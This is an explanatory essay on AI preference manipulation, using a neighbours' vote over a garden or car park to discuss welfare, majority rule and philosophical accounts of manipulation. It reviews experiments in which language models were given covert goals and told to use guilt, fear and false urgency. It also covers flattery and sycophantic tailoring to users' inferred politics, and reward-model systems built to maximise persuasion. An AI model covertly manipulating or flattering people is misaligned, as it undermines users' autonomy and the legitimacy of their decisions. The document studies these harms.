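# Preference manipulation by AI: its effects on welfare and democratic legitimacy

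## Preferences and why they are used to judge welfare and settle public decisions

Preference manipulation by AI is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people want by exploiting flaws in their reasoning or bypassing it. The systems mainly involved are assistants that talk with millions of people at once and recommender systems that choose which posts, songs or products each person sees. The subject draws on experiments in persuasion, welfare economics (which asks whether a policy leaves people better off) and the theory of democracy. Welfare economists and defenders of majority voting usually start from what people want, so if AI can change what people want, it can change the basis of their arguments.

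Suppose five neighbours jointly own an empty plot of land. At the start of March, Ana, Ben and Carla want a garden on it, and Dev and Elsa want a car park. They agree to vote in a month. Until then, each discusses the choice with the same AI assistant, asking about drainage, costs and planning rules. The company that owns the assistant also sells charging points for electric cars, and has set it up to favour the car park. In April, Ben and Carla vote with Dev and Elsa, and the car park wins four to one.

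Ben wants fresh vegetables as much as ever, but he now believes that nothing will grow in that soil. Carla has learned nothing new about the plot, but she now cares more about parking near her door than about growing things. Nobody bribed or threatened either of them, and the count was honest. Whether the assistant manipulated them depends on how manipulation is defined, which is disputed, and on details such as whether the soil really is bad.

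### What counts as a preference

Economists and philosophers use "preference" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff take a preference to be a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. Ben's view of the soil is a belief because it concerns a matter of fact, and he is wrong if the soil turns out to be fine. A desire also differs from a preference, because it has a single object. Carla can strongly want both a garden and a parking space, but we can't infer how she will vote until she compares them.

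Most experiments on persuasion record attitudes, not preferences. An attitude is how far a person agrees with a statement or favours a policy or candidate, usually measured on a rating scale. If Ana rates the garden 9 out of 10 and the car park 3 in March, then 7 and 5 in April, each rating has moved two points, but she still prefers the garden. If Ben's ratings go from 6 and 5 to 5 and 6, each has moved only one point, but his vote has switched to the car park. The average shift on a scale therefore doesn't show how many people would now choose differently, because that also depends on how close they were to switching.

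*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) proposes a wider definition, which counts as a preference any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking for something. This suits the study of habit-forming products, but votes and welfare comparisons need rankings, which a liking alone does not provide. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences in economics are judgments that one thing is better than another, all things considered. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2022), replies that economists can do without any explicit definition of that kind. He may well be right about predicting bread sales, but anyone asking whether a company has tampered with a preference has to say what a preference is.

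Ben and Carla changed their votes by different routes, which illustrate the distinction between basic and derived preferences. A basic preference is for something a person wants for its own sake, while a derived preference depends on beliefs about what leads to what. For example, a voter who wants clean air for its own sake may favour a tax on exhaust fumes only because she thinks it will cut pollution.

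An example based loosely on a model that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1977 shows how beliefs and values combine to form a preference. The worth of an option is the average worth of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is. Suppose clean air is worth 10 to the voter and the tax costs her 4. She thinks the chance of clean air is 0.2 without the tax and 0.8 with it. Having no tax is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the tax is worth 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4, so she favours the tax. If someone convinces her that the tax would raise the chance only to 0.3, its worth falls to −1 and she opposes it, although she values clean air as much as before. If instead her beliefs stay the same but clean air becomes worth only 5 to her, the tax is worth 0 and having no tax is worth 1, so she opposes the tax, just as she did when only her beliefs changed. Jeffrey's model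 covers only the change of belief, since it holds the worth of the final outcomes fixed.

On a view that goes back to David Hume, we can use reason to criticize a derived preference by showing that it rests on a false belief, but not to criticize a basic preference that is consistent with the person's other preferences. A soil test might bring Ben back to the garden, but it won't bring back Carla, whose preference is basic. Other philosophers think basic preferences can be criticized too, for instance when they conflict with what a person wants to want, as when a smoker wishes she had no taste for smoking.

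In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker questioned whether basic preferences change at all. They argued that addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing are all compatible with stable preferences, once one allows for changes in information, prices and income. If they were right, every case like Carla's would really be a case like Ben's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives reasons to think otherwise. Children outgrow their favourite activities, and it would be odd to explain this only by their learning new facts about those activities. Self-restraint also makes little sense unless a person's appetites can change. It seems more plausible that basic preferences can change, though this does not show that a month of conversation is enough to change them.

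### Choices and answers as evidence

Nobody can directly observe how a person ranks options, so economists mostly infer the ranking from the person's choices and call the result revealed preference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed going further and defining preferences by choices, with no mention of mental states, but few economists fully accepted this definition.

Inferring preferences from choices is difficult partly because choices also depend on beliefs. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, gives the example of taking an aspirin, which reflects a dislike of pain but also the beliefs that aspirin relieves pain and that this white object is an aspirin. The options on offer can also carry information. In a case that Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff describe, a visitor stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when his friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. He learned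 something about his friend from the second offer, but someone who inferred his preferences from his choices alone would conclude that his ranking of tea and going home had reversed.

Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) that behaviour alone cannot show both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it. An observer also has to assume something about what good reasoning looks like. A man who keeps losing at cards to his small daughter may be trying to win and playing badly, or he may be losing on purpose.

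Stated preferences, which are collected by asking people what they want, also have faults. People misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can sway the answer. Some psychologists think that people often have no settled ranking of their options until somebody asks, and construct one in order to answer. If Carla had never really weighed the garden against the car park before March, the assistant supplied a preference more than it overturned one. Her reply in March and her vote in April would both depend partly on the setting in which she gave them.

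### From rankings to welfare and to a decision

Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and that they prefer one thing to another because it pleases them more. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should settle for people's rankings of their options. Economists then began to use these rankings to judge welfare. On the simplest version of this approach, a person is better off the more of her preferences are satisfied. Few philosophers accept this without some way to filter out misinformed or self-defeating preferences, and they disagree about which filter to use.

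To judge what is better for a whole group, an economist has to combine many people's preferences into one verdict, which is called aggregation. Under the most cautious test, named after Pareto, a change is an improvement only if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers things as they were. This test does not settle the March choice between the garden and the car park, because each has supporters. Cost-benefit analysis resolves such conflicts by putting a money value on each person's gain or loss and adding them up. If Ana, Ben and Carla would each pay up to 200 dollars to have the garden and Dev and Elsa would each pay up to 250 for the car park, the garden wins by 600 to 500.

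Majority rule needs less information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* writes a vote for one option as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. The rule adds up the votes, and the sign of the total settles the matter. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. It has to

- give a verdict for every possible combination of votes,
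- treat all voters alike,
- treat both options alike, and
- respond to changes of vote, so that a shift towards one option never counts against it and always breaks a tie in its favour.

Those conditions are a large part of the rule's appeal. None of them mentions how anyone came to vote as they did.

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Kenneth Arrow (1950), whose work founded the modern theory of collective choice, described markets and elections as ways of combining the tastes of many individuals. He looked for a procedure that leads from "known individual tastes" to a social decision. He is best known for proving that no such procedure meets a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more options. The neighbours have only two options, so they face a different problem.

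Arrow allowed for different tastes by requiring a procedure to work for many "profiles", each a full list of everyone's rankings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. If the same people had different tastes, they would make up a different profile. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that a change of tastes gives "a new world and a new order", and that nobody should expect the new social ranking to bear any particular relation to the old one. That dispute was about how the social rankings for two profiles should relate to each other, and it provides no reason to act on one profile rather than the other.

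### When the yardstick moves

Taking preferences as given has advantages, which Bowles lists before rejecting the assumption as unrealistic. The assumption gives economists a common framework for very different problems, and it discourages officials from trying to engineer people's minds. It also reflects how little anyone knows about where wants come from, and it rules out the simplistic argument that scarcity would vanish if people wanted different things. Friedrich Hayek told economists to take preferences as given, but Dold and Lewis (2022), in *F.A. Hayek on the political economy of endogenous preferences*, find several places in his work where changeable preferences play a significant part.

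Preferences are endogenous when a system or institution partly produces them and people then judge it by how well it satisfies them. Writing about markets, schools and workplaces, Bowles argues that if a policy changes what people want, economists must account for that change to predict the policy's effects accurately or evaluate it coherently. He also distinguishes a new preference, which a person carries into other situations, from a change in behaviour that is only a response to immediate incentives and leaves her preferences as they were.

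By that test, Bowles's evidence was only suggestive. In an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke (1965), working on set tasks for less than four hours changed people's attitudes on unrelated subjects, including the family. But Bowles concedes that nobody knew how long such traits last after people leave the setting that produced them. Franklin and colleagues extend the worry to AI, because recommender systems change what people do, and what people do shapes what they come to like. They call for research but do not measure any such change.

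If the neighbours' preferences really have changed, the decision changes too. With +1 for each neighbour who prefers the garden and −1 for each who prefers the car park, the March total is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = +1, and the garden wins. The April total is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −3, and the car park wins, although the people, the plot and the rule are the same. Each result gives the majority at the time what it wants. The table shows how many of the five would get the option they prefer.

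| Use of the plot | By March preferences | By April preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Car park | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

If we score each outcome by the preferences people hold when it comes about, the assistant has made the neighbours better off, because a garden in March would have pleased three of them and a car park in April pleases four. If it had also won over Ana, the car park would have pleased all five and passed even Pareto's more cautious test. But if we score both outcomes by the March preferences, the car park is the worse choice. The table gives no reason to use one month's preferences rather than the other's.

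Changing how the votes are counted is not an easy fix either. Suppose the neighbours throw out Ben's and Carla's votes because the assistant influenced them. The car park still wins by two to one, although Ben and Carla both wanted a garden before the influence began. The garden wins only if their March votes replace their April ones, which means overruling what two adults now say they want. Either change also gives up the equal treatment of voters, which is part of the case for majority rule.

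This raises two questions. The first, about welfare, is whether the neighbours are better off with the car park, and whether to go by their judgment in March or in April. Preferences may be the wrong measure altogether. The second, about authority, is whether a vote of four to one gives Ana, who lost and will have to live beside a car park, a reason to accept the result, given how two of the four votes came about. Answering one question need not settle the other. The car park might suit all five of them and the vote still give Ana no reason to accept it, or the vote might bind her even though everyone would have been happier with the garden.

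## What separates manipulation from persuasion

An AI that changes someone's vote hasn't necessarily manipulated them, since a good campaigner might have done the same. Persuasion covers any communication intended to change what someone believes, wants or does, and much of it is harmless. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers people evidence and arguments and leaves them to judge, and with coercion, which works by force or threats. They disagree about what lies between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making someone doubt her own judgment. A good definition has to cover all of these but exclude harmless influence, such as wearing a suit to a job interview.

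### Accounts that start from reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that manipulation influences people without sufficiently engaging their rational abilities. Christiano (2021), in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, objects that people often reason badly without knowing it and pass their bad reasoning on to others. Suppose Dev once saw a rat in a garden, sincerely concludes that gardens bring rats, and convinces Elsa. His argument barely engages her reason, but he is mistaken rather than manipulative.

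The philosopher Allen Wood holds that a manipulator changes someone's mind by subverting the operation of her rational abilities. Christiano replies that manipulators often exploit a weakness without making it worse. For example, a speaker who discredits a politician by naming his disreputable friends relies on the audience to infer guilt by association, but the audience reasons no worse afterwards. Wood could answer that reasoning can go wrong on one occasion without lasting damage. Massimo Renzo similarly argues that manipulators use our ability to act for reasons to make us respond badly to those reasons. It is then difficult to say which reasons count, because what is prudent, what is moral and what seems sensible to the person herself can all differ.

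Christian Coons and Michael Weber distinguish manipulation from persuasion by the manipulator's attitude. In the version Christiano discusses, manipulators don't care whether the other person reaches the belief or action in a justified way. He points out that some manipulators do care. They would rather give reasons, but they expect reasons to fail, so they reluctantly use something else.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, defends the related view that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator picks a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" made readers think of laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. This version accounts for the regretful manipulator, who chose his method because it would work, however he felt about it. It accounts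 less well for a seller who gives a sound argument only because sound arguments sell. He seems just as indifferent, yet his customer has received good reasons and acted on them.

### Hidden influence, faulty states and known flaws

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known account in debates about technology. It defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Framing effects fit this definition well. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and few would notice that the wording had influenced them.

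But some manipulation is open, and the victim can see what is happening. Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, from Moti Gorin, a man competing for a promotion keeps offering drinks to his rival, a recovering alcoholic, and makes no secret of why.

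Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Robert Noggle's 1996 account the most significant of its kind. Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation, so the definition covers both deceit and inducing unwarranted guilt. Noggle uses the manipulator's own ideals, so a zealot who spreads a falsehood he believes is not manipulating anyone. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which spreading the falsehood is manipulation whatever the zealot believes.

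Nagging is a hard case for Noggle's account of manipulation, because a nagged parent need not believe or feel anything inappropriate. In 2025 he widened the account to include a second kind of mistake, giving in against one's own better judgment. The wider account may still miss some nagging, since a parent who buys a phone to stop a child's nagging may have correctly judged that a quiet house is worth the money.

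Christiano doubts that anyone will find a complete definition and offers a sufficient condition instead. One person wrongfully manipulates another if

- he moves her towards a belief or action through a flawed process of reasoning,
- he knows this works because she doesn't notice the flaw or can't correct it, and
- without the flaw she would have gone a different way, against his purpose.

The flaw might be a false premise, a hasty inference, or fear that interferes with her thinking. The word "wrongfully" is a problem here. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a hypothetical interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If he used a false premise, he would meet all three conditions, but few people would call this wrong on balance.

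Christiano also describes an impersonal kind of manipulation, which he calls "objective" and uses in an argument about political equality. A person or group sets in motion a process that takes advantage of flaws in many people's reasoning, and intends or at least welcomes the result. The process may work on only a small fraction of the people it reaches, and nobody has to know which ones. Christiano doesn't count people as manipulated if they had every means of avoiding the influence and were simply reckless.

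Shlomo Cohen concluded in 2025 that no set of conditions will fit every case of manipulation, and that manipulation is a matter of degree. Barnhill suggests that for practical purposes we can often skip the definition, identify the feature that prompted the complaint, and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable.

### Influence that nobody intended

Most of these accounts concern intentions. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that this makes them hard to apply to social media. He imagines a user, Alice, who scrolls through photos of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, then sees an advertisement for a concert and buys tickets. A learning algorithm chose that order because similar users had clicked on such advertisements after seeing such photos. Suppose instead that no advertisement appears, but her friend Brandon happens to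 message her at that moment to suggest the concert. Alice may decide just as badly, but Brandon hasn't manipulated her, because he knew nothing about her mood.

The comparison with Brandon suggests that manipulation needs an intention, and Graff looks for one in the company, its employees and the algorithm itself. The company is a doubtful candidate because many philosophers think a group's intentions are only those of its members, and because companies control what they reveal about their aims. Nys and Engelen (2022) cite Google's advice to app makers to consider several ways of maximising revenue, but Graff answers that this is not evidence of the kind of influence Google had in mind. Each employee may have been unable to foresee an effect that the company as a whole could have foreseen. Whether software can intend anything is too controversial to base the argument on.

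One response is to drop the requirement of intention. Pepp and colleagues (2022) hold that a thing's behaviour is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in the way it does. Brandon would have sent the same message whatever Alice's mood, whereas the feed looks as it does because feeds like it produce clicks. In the blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk requires only that the influence be non-accidental, so recommender systems and generative AI can qualify.

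Graff objects that nobody can fully explain the output of a deep neural network. That seems too strong as a reply to Pepp and colleagues, since engineers do know that they rewarded the network for clicks. But they may not know whether it gets those clicks by making Alice insecure or by showing her concerts she will enjoy, and this difference separates manipulation from a good recommendation.

Other replies focus on the people who build and run the system. Christiano's impersonal version requires only that someone starts the process and welcomes its effects, which would include a company that discovers how its feed works and is glad to keep it running. Graff would rather avoid the word "manipulation". He proposes that online influence is wrong when it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. He thinks a platform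 can be negligent whatever it intended, just as a landlord is at fault if his neglected building collapses on the tenants.

Nys and Engelen object to accounts of this kind, arguing that people often fall short of rational standards even without a platform's influence. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that exposing people to asbestos is wrong even if we never learn who fell ill because of it. His reply depends on evidence that feeds leave people worse placed to decide than ordinary life does. He argues that this is plausible, mostly using illustrative examples.

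### Four cases

Small changes to the neighbours' story show how much the accounts differ. Suppose each of these things happened to many people besides Ben and Carla.

- **Selected facts.** The assistant gives Ben forty true facts, all in favour of the car park, and he takes them for a fair survey. The company knows that people make this mistake.
- **Unchecked errors.** The assistant openly argues for the car park with dozens of figures. Some are wrong, and Ben can't check them. The company set it up to win arguments and doesn't know which figures are wrong. (In experiments on political persuasion, dense factual argument and inaccuracy have tended to go together.)
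- **Flattery.** A companion app praises Carla's judgment every evening and then recommends the car park. Its owner knows that people who hear such praise stop questioning the advice.
- **Ranking.** A video feed learns that quarrels over parking keep Carla watching, and she comes to care about parking. Its makers wanted her attention and never meant to change what she wants.

| Manipulation as | Selected facts | Unchecked errors | Flattery | Ranking |
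|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging reason too little | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Subverting reason | No | No | Arguably | Arguably |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no intention is needed |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | Only if Carla doesn't notice | No, if someone must mean to hide it |
| Inducing a faulty state | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Knowing use of a flaw | Yes | No | Yes | No |
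| "Objective" manipulation | Yes | If the company welcomes the errors | Yes | If the makers learn of the effect and welcome it |

The accounts disagree most about the selected facts. Ben reasons well from a biased sample, so this is not manipulation under the first two accounts, although the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry warns that even purely informational influence might be manipulative in its choice of what to present. If the assistant had told Ben at the start that it was arguing for one side, its influence would not have been hidden. He could also have allowed for the bias, which would weaken the case for calling it manipulation under the last three accounts. Disclosure would make no difference if manipulation is indifference to reasons, because the assistant would still be choosing facts for their effect.

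Few accounts of manipulation cover the errors, even though Ben ends up with false beliefs that he can't correct. This suggests that manipulation isn't the only thing to worry about. A company that releases an assistant without checking its figures may be negligent, and Ben's vote is as poorly informed as it would be if someone had manipulated him. Whether the ranking case counts as manipulation depends almost entirely on whether manipulation requires intention.

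### How a definition becomes a measurement

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) is a Google DeepMind study that tests the company's Gemini 3 Pro. It treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It separates process harm, which lies in the attempt whether or not it works, from outcome harm, which occurs when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

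The study measured the process by counting eight cues in the model's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The list doesn't include flattery or the one-sided selection of true facts, so a model could behave exactly as in two of the four cases above and score zero.

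The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the investment task, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three groups. One group read a set of cards. The other two exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them in a particular direction. The researchers told the model to use the manipulative cues with one of these groups, while for the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

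The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what the conversation added to one-sided material. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to sign a petition, consult an adviser, or give up part of their bonus to make a donation or try a supplement. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and charities.

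Participants counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards favoured. Those who started on that side counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. In the investment and health tasks, the scale ran between two options, so a flip there also meant that the participant's preference had reversed.

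### Cues, beliefs and conduct

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when Akbulut and colleagues told it to use cues, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal. They did not report cue rates for investment or health because they had checked their counting method only on policy conversations.

These rates depend on the judgment of the AI that did the counting. It was 94.8% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts, but on examples chosen to be difficult, it matched ordinary people's labels only 57.3% of the time. Experts who looked at a few of the difficult examples agreed with the AI only slightly more than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and with ordinary people no more than chance. So people disagree about whether a particular reply is manipulative, just as philosophers disagree about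 how to define manipulation.

The results for beliefs and conduct are odds ratios. In the investment task, 327 people flipped after talking to the model instructed to use the cues and 175 did not, which gives odds of 327 ÷ 175 = 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. The ratio of the two is 3.44. This corresponds to 65% flipping after the conversation and 35% after the cards. The table gives the ratio first for the model instructed to use the cues, then for the model with only a hidden goal. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards.

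| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped view | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Petition or adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model was most effective on investment, where it also led more people to stake real bonus money. On policy, it changed views and led more people to sign petitions, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. On health, it had no clear effect on what people did, and when given only a hidden goal, it strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. This may be partly because the health cards looked like reviews from other users and were more persuasive than the policy and investment cards. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more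 repetitive on health. Results from India mostly differed from those in the other two countries. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign up or pay, even though fewer of them strengthened their views.

On policy, the instructions more than tripled the share of replies with a cue but barely changed how often the model succeeded. The odds ratio for flipping views was 2.10 with the instructions and 1.83 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The instructions did help in some cases, including strengthening views on investment and flipping them on health. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's side, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more change. These are only correlations, and they were not corrected for the number tested. A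 model might also appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) got a much clearer result in *CogManip*, a test without human participants. They had 13 models talk to simulated users in 1,000 scenarios and scored each dialogue for 15 strategies, this time including flattery. The higher the total score, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of about −0.89. But versions of one model, GPT-4o, both played the users and judged the dialogues, so the correlation may partly reflect how that model identifies manipulation and simulates people's responses to it. The results from human participants are better evidence on whether manipulative tactics work.

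The scoring in *CogManip* also partly gets around the intention problem, because the judge reads the model's written reasoning as well as its replies. A plan to exploit someone's loneliness would count against a model even if its reply looked kind. This leaves open whether such a plan amounts to an intention, a question Graff thought too controversial to rely on.

If manipulation is defined by process, testers can look for it before anyone is harmed, and failed attempts count. But they will find only the cues on their list. In the policy conversations where the model had only a hidden goal, more than nine in ten replies contained none of the eight cues, yet the model still flipped more people than the cards did. Participants in that group also tended to agree that the model had given them a balanced view (an average rating of 3.70 out of 5), though it had been instructed to take one side.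 If manipulation is hidden influence, the count missed nearly everything that made those conversations manipulative.

Outcomes alone don't distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a changed belief may result from good arguments, manipulative cues or both. The measure also doesn't show that anyone ended up worse off, since it would be unethical to do participants real harm. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

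Christiano's third condition concerns whether people would have reached a different conclusion without the flaw in their reasoning. To test this, an experimenter could tell participants about the hidden goal, supply the facts that the model left out, and ask for their view again. Akbulut and colleagues took their last measurements before the debriefing, so their figures can't show how many of the new opinions participants would have kept after it.

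## How messages are tailored to a person, and what tailoring adds

The company in the neighbours' story could use information about them in three ways. First, it could send its case for the car park only to Ben and Carla, because Dev and Elsa already agree and Ana is unlikely to change her mind. Choosing who receives a message is called targeting. Second, it could write to Ben about soil and to Carla about parking. Changing the content to suit what the sender knows about each person is called tailoring. Third, the assistant could open with the same argument for both and then adapt to their replies. If Ben says he could buy fresh topsoil, it can tell him what topsoil costs.

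People call all three "personalisation", but evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others. Adapting within a conversation needs no stored profile, so a chatbot that experimenters describe as "non-personalised" may start with no information about Ben and still be answering his particular objections a minute later.

### The personalisation loop

Tailoring to a profile can run as a loop. The persuader collects data about a person, infers their traits or opinions, chooses or writes a message to match, observes the response, and adjusts the profile or the next message.

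Software could already do much of the collecting and inferring before chatbots became popular. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) lists programs that estimate personality from Facebook likes, the wording of posts, profile pictures, card spending and phone sensors. Conversations with chatbots are a newer source of personal information. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), marketing professor Jake Teeny points out that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant, and that the chatbot could also prompt them to reveal things useful to advertisers.

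According to *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), language models can reliably infer people's politics even from forum posts that aren't openly political. Private chat logs seem to be less reliable. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested them with data from 212 people in India, using a score out of 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. ChatGPT logs scored 0.78 for education, 0.54 for age and 0.52 for voting preference, so a company that had only the chat logs would often be wrong about how someone votes. Google searches did better on gender (0.90) and income (0.62).

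Writing the message used to be the slow step because a person had to do it, so a campaign might produce a few versions, each for a large group. Matz and colleagues got usable advertisements by giving a language model one-line instructions, so a persuader can now generate a new message for every recipient.

An advertisement may get only a click in response, whereas a chatbot gets a reply that often includes the person's reason for disagreeing. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) automated how a chatbot adjusts its messages during a conversation. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations with earlier participants to predict how far a reply would change someone's view. At each turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's view most. In a personalised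 version, the reward model also used the person's starting opinion, their written reasons for it, and nine facts such as age and party. The system did not build up information about one person over many conversations.

An assistant with long-term memory could tailor messages without buying or guessing a profile, because its user supplies one while asking for help with other things. If Carla complained in January about circling the block for a parking space, the assistant could bring it up in March when trying to persuade her. Ordinary assistants already tailor some answers, even when they aren't being used to persuade. ChatGPT can retain users' opinions through its memory and custom instructions, and *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that its answers to invented users shifted to match the politics it inferred. Agreeing with users doesn't necessarily change their minds,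 but it might earn trust that a persuader could use later.

### What a profile adds

Matz and colleagues reported gains from psychological tailoring across seven small studies with 1,788 people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements aimed at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as extraverts and introverts. 120 people compared the two on an 11-point scale and filled in a personality questionnaire. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, ratings shifted about 0.40 standard deviations towards the extraverts' advertisement. In a repeat with 471 people, the figure was 0.29. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted which advertisements people favoured, but agreeableness did not. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities made no detectable difference.

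These two studies compared well-matched advertisements with ones written for the opposite personality, so the results don't show how either would compare with a generic one. This matters because a mismatched message can be less effective than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that mismatched donation appeals did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of the two. People can also judge an advertisement effective without being moved by it, but Matz and colleagues still found an advantage for tailored messages when they used other measures in their later studies.

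Political experiments have mostly found smaller effects from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 demographic facts about each participant and measured how much its messages changed people's attitudes. The tailored messages were persuasive, but no more so than the generic ones. Changing how many facts the model received, or which ones, didn't alter this result.

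Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested tailoring and conversation in the same experiments. GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on the place of teachers' politics in the classroom (1,819 participants). Participants read a generic message, read a message tailored to their answers at the start of the survey, argued with the model for six turns, or had a six-turn "motivational interview" meant to draw out their own reasons for changing position. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the effects would grow in that order. All four approaches shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and none was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of two points or more, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

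A debate experiment at first seemed to show a large effect from tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short debates with either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Half the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who lacked them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

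Testing whether the six facts made GPT-4 more persuasive requires comparing its two versions directly. The ratio of their odds is 1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49, an increase of about 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues corrected the figure to P = 0.07 in an *Author Correction* (2026), citing a calculation error. The experiment is therefore compatible with a profile adding nothing or adding a great deal. Human opponents gained no detectable advantage from the same facts.

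Hackenburg and colleagues had far more data, from experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. They tried putting the person's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training the model on conversations that came with personal data, and using the personalised reward model. Taken together, these methods added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without personalisation, a gain of about 5%. No method added more than one point in any experiment. Training models to persuade, and telling them to supply more information, made a larger difference. The 0.43-point figure is the best estimate so far of how much a profile adds to a political conversation, and Argyle and colleagues could not have detected an effect that small.

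### Why the results conflict

Tailoring to a profile helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose half the voters in a town drive to work. An argument about parking moves drivers 9 points towards supporting a car park and everyone else 7. An argument about flooding moves drivers 6 points and everyone else 8. If the company sends everybody the parking argument, the average shift is 8 points. If it sends each voter the argument that works better on them, the average rises to 8.5. Even perfect tailoring adds only half a point here, because the parking argument already works well on both groups.

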